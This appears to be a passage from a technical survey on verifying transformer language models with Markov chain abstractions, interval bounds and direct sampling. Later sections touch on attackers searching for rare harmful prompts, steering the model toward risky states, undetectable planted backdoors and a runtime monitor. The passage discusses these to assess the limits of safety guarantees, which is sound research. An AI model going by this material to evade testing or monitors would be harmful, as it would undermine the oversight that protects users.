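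Bian and Abate give a condition under which merging is safe. All prefixes in a state must have the same label, and for any two of them, the probabilities of moving to any group of the merged states must differ by at most ε. The bound above then applies. They test this on a weather model in which humidity can take any value from 0 to 1. After cutting the humidity range into 1,000 intervals, they compute a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days in the next three. The exact value is 0.3658, well inside their stated margin of 0.003. (Their own theorem guarantees only ε = 0.002 for 1,000 intervals, so the margin should be 0.006.)

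The proof of the condition relied on a formula for the weather, and no comparable formula describes how a transformer's predictions vary within a cluster of activations. Comparing predictions for a sample of prefixes can show that a state is too coarse, but the largest difference may be between prefixes outside the sample.

It is also not enough for each prefix to resemble its nearest neighbours. Bian and Abate construct a row of states in which adjacent states differ by at most ε, but the two ends behave in opposite ways. Under a weaker definition of closeness, from earlier papers that Abate wrote or co-wrote, the whole row counts as one group, so two starting states count as similar even though one is certain to reach a given label within two steps and the other never does.

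### Intervals and learned chains

One remedy is to record a range for each transition probability. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) defines an interval Markov chain as a set of states with a lower and an upper limit on every transition probability. A checker then computes the lowest and highest probability of the property that these limits allow. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018) distinguishes an interpretation in which the probabilities are fixed but unknown from one in which they can change within their limits at every visit to a state. Merged states need the second interpretation, because a different prefix may lead to each visit.

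In the four-state chain, suppose the probability of moving from neutral to the unsafe end is between 0 and 0.1, with the safe end making up the difference. The probability of reaching the unsafe end is then at least 0.01 and at most 0.9 × 0.1/0.2 + 0.01 = 0.46. The true probability is in this range if the limits hold for every prefix, but the range is too wide to determine whether most requirements are met.

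Researchers disagree about whether such bounds can be useful for AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of dangerous systems should provide a proof, or a sound limit on the probability of harm, relative to a mathematical model of the world. Where possible, that model should overestimate what the system might do, as the interval chain does. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, called it "risible" to claim that overestimates can be both sound and informative. That is too sweeping for narrow systems, since the diverted probability bounded the risk of a misordered plan at 2.6% on average for the best-trained manufacturing network. None of the methods covered so far gives a comparable bound for a chatbot writing hundreds of tokens.

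If the transition probabilities are estimated from counts, statistical methods can provide the intervals. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes the usual method. The user divides the permitted failure probability δ among the transitions, computes a confidence interval for each from Hoeffding's inequality, and solves the resulting interval model. Small samples give wide intervals. If a given side of a die has not come up in five throws, its probability could still be as high as 0.55 at δ = 0.1. For a chain with 1,000 transitions and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 5.3 million observations of each state to estimate every probability to within 0.001. Meggendorfer and colleagues use better statistical methods to reduce the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude. They also warn that the final answer can be less precise than the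 estimated transition probabilities, as happened with the generator of 500-step texts.

Rare states take the most data to learn. *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) proves that the number of observations needed to learn a chain from one long run depends on the probability of its rarest state and on how quickly the influence of its starting state fades. No amount of data proves that an unseen transition is impossible. Guarantees for properties without a step limit therefore need extra information, such as a list of the possible transitions or, in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015), a minimum transition probability. Without top-k or nucleus truncation, a language model gives every token some positive probability, often a tiny one, so neither kind of information helps much.

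All these guarantees for learned chains assume that the system is a Markov chain over the chosen states. They allow for uncertainty about the probabilities but not for a bad choice of states. When harmless and risky prefixes share a state, the confidence interval narrows around 0.01 as data accumulate and soon excludes 0.1, the true risk after a risky prefix.

### Sampling the transformer directly

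The alternative is to run the transformer many times and label its outputs. By the same reasoning as in the PAC test, if 3,000 independent runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.001. For a limit of 0.01, 299 runs without a failure are enough. Estimating an unknown probability to within 0.01 with the same confidence takes about 18,400 runs. These numbers do not depend on the vocabulary, the length of the text or the size of the transformer, and there is no ε to account for because no model is extracted.

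Unrolling can compete with sampling on short texts. In the experiments of Wadhwa and colleagues on code of up to 32 tokens, the most thorough search computed 6,126 next-token distributions per prompt and left an interval 0.153 wide on average. The same amount of computation would produce about 190 complete samples, enough for an interval about 0.20 wide at 95% confidence. The search interval is slightly narrower and is guaranteed to contain the true value. On longer texts sampling has the advantage, because the width of its interval depends only on the number of samples.

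A chain built by counting transitions gives no better estimate of how often replies end unsafely than the samples themselves. Suppose 55 of 1,000 complete replies end unsafely, and each transition probability is estimated from its frequency. However the unfinished prefixes are merged, the checker will find that the chain reaches the unsafe end with probability exactly 0.055, which could be calculated from the samples before the extraction. The figures match because the expected number of visits to each state in the chain, including the unsafe end, equals the average number of visits per recorded reply.

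Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, compared learned chains with direct sampling on benchmark systems whose true answers they could compute. Both methods were given the same amount of time, between 30 seconds and 30 minutes. Sampling was significantly more accurate, and the learned chains did well mainly on systems with few states. For one protocol with very rare events, the learned chains gave a probability of zero, and sampling did not produce a useful estimate either. For another, the true probability of electing a leader jumped as the number of permitted rounds increased. Sampling reproduced the jump, but the learned chain gave a smooth curve that was far from the true values for three to five rounds.

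Extraction can still be worth the effort if the property has no time limit. A sampled run is finite, so sampling alone cannot show whether an agent that runs indefinitely will eventually enter a bad state. A chain with loops gives an answer, but the answer applies to the transformer only if the merged prefixes behave alike, because the general error bound approaches 1 as L grows.

The same sampled texts can be stored and relabeled for each property, so having many properties to check is not a strong reason to build a chain. Estimating the probabilities of 100 properties to within 0.01, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate, takes about 41,500 runs, compared with 18,400 for one property. A chain is more useful for estimating at every step how likely an unfinished run is to end badly, as the monitor in *ProbGuard* does.

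Extracted models are also good at producing counterexamples. The most probable path to a violation is often short and easy to understand. If the transformer gives the same text a positive probability, the violation is real, even if the rest of the extracted model is inaccurate.

For very rare events, the model must contain the transformer's own probabilities instead of sample counts. Suppose a harmful text has twelve tokens, each with probability 0.3 given the tokens before it. The text has a probability of about one in 1.9 million, so a tester would need about 5.6 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A tester who knows the wording can compute the probability exactly from twelve next-token distributions, but this doesn't make it any easier to rule out all other harmful texts.

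### When the labels are wrong

A checker adds up the probability of texts that some rule or classifier has labelled unsafe. Suppose the transformer writes an unsafe text with probability 0.001, and the classifier catches 90% of unsafe texts but also flags 1% of safe ones. The labelled rate is

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0109.

The transformer therefore fails a limit of 0.01, although its true rate is a tenth of that limit. Classifier errors can also make a transformer pass when it should fail. If the classifier misses half of all unsafe texts and never raises a false alarm, a true rate of 0.015 gives a measured rate of 0.0075, which is under the limit.

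If the classifier's detection and false-alarm rates are known, one can estimate the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the labelled rate and dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here, (0.0109 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) recovers the true rate of 0.001. But if the classifier actually flags 0.5% of safe texts instead of 1%, the same labelled rate implies a true rate of 0.0066. For rare harms, the classifier's false-alarm rate may need more careful measurement than the transformer. A certified interval has the same weakness, because it bounds the probability that a text is flagged, not the probability that it is unsafe.

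### Other prompts, attackers and settings

Verdicts for single prompts support a claim about real use only if the prompts are representative of that use. For the manufacturing network, Spieker and colleagues calculate the share of test parts for which a correctly ordered plan has a probability of at least 0.9. The share is 25% for the version trained on 10% of the data, 97% at 30%, and 100% at 50% or more. Each chain gives a lower bound on the probability, so the true shares for these parts cannot be lower. Spieker and colleagues make no claim about real use for the molecule network, because their 200 beginnings were not a random sample from any real use.

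For a chatbot, one could draw prompts at random from real traffic. If 299 of them all pass, at most 1% of that traffic would fail, with 95% confidence, but this holds only while the traffic stays the same. Dalrymple and colleagues make this point with a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a failure. Its record may stop being a guide if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. (They also infer that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is a little too strong, since a car with exactly that rate has a 37% chance of a clean record.)

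If one prompt in a million triggers a harmful reply, a test of 3,000 random prompts will miss the problem 99.7% of the time. An attacker searches for such prompts deliberately and needs to find only one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They conclude that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a system that people will try to break. A developer could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

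Their argument also applies to a model extracted from test runs, which cannot contain behaviour that the tests never triggered. An attacker can steer the transformer towards the risky prefixes in a merged state, so security requires a limit on risk that holds for the worst prompt, not the average risk recorded for that state.

Changing the decoding settings also invalidates a verdict. If a transformer is choosing between two tokens and gives the unsafe one a probability of 0.01 at temperature 1, that probability rises to 0.09 at temperature 2. Spieker and colleagues rebuilt their chains at five temperatures. For the versions trained on 30% and 70% of the data, the share of parts that met the ordering requirement stayed at 97% or more up to temperature 1 and dropped sharply at 1.3. They describe temperatures up to 1 as certified safe, but they tested only 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The drop at 1.3 does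 not prove that the network produced more misordered plans, because at higher temperatures more of the probability falls below the extraction thresholds and goes to the sink.

Some providers of closed models return only text. The clustering method of Song and colleagues needs the model's activations, and unrolling needs token probabilities. One could estimate these probabilities from repeated calls, but getting just one to within 0.001 takes about 1.8 million calls. Direct sampling and query learning still work with text alone, though if the provider updates the model, the earlier results describe the previous network.

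### From the text to the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about harm, which requires a model of what happens after the transformer produces its output. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that sufficiently accurate data about the starting conditions would be very hard to get. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that one such proposal would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more hopeful about future research but accepts that current techniques cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

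These objections are weaker when the environment is software. For example, a proof that a sandbox blocks all network access doesn't require a model of the transformer inside it, and it holds for every prompt, including an attacker's. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends verifying the infrastructure around AI systems and predicts that AI coding agents will make this easier. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly supports verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the AI systems themselves.

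### Which claim each route supports

*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals as different types of formal guarantee. The routes from a transformer to a verdict also differ in the type of guarantee they give. Every claim in the table also assumes that the labels are correct and that the network and its settings have not changed.

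| Route | Claim it supports about the transformer | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Merged model | An estimate of the probability, which becomes a bound only if ε is known and small enough for the horizon. Any violation that the transformer reproduces is certain. | Prefixes in the same state behave alike, and the data resemble actual use. |
| Unrolled tree | For one prompt and up to L tokens, the probability certainly lies in the computed interval. | Token probabilities are available. The interval is useful only if little probability goes to the sink. |
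| Given states | The exact probability that the agent violates the property in the modelled environment. | The agent uses no history beyond the current state, and the model of the environment is correct. |
| Direct sampling | With a stated confidence, the failure rate is below a limit, for example 0.001 after 3,000 clean runs. | The runs are independent, and the prompts are a random sample of those in use. |
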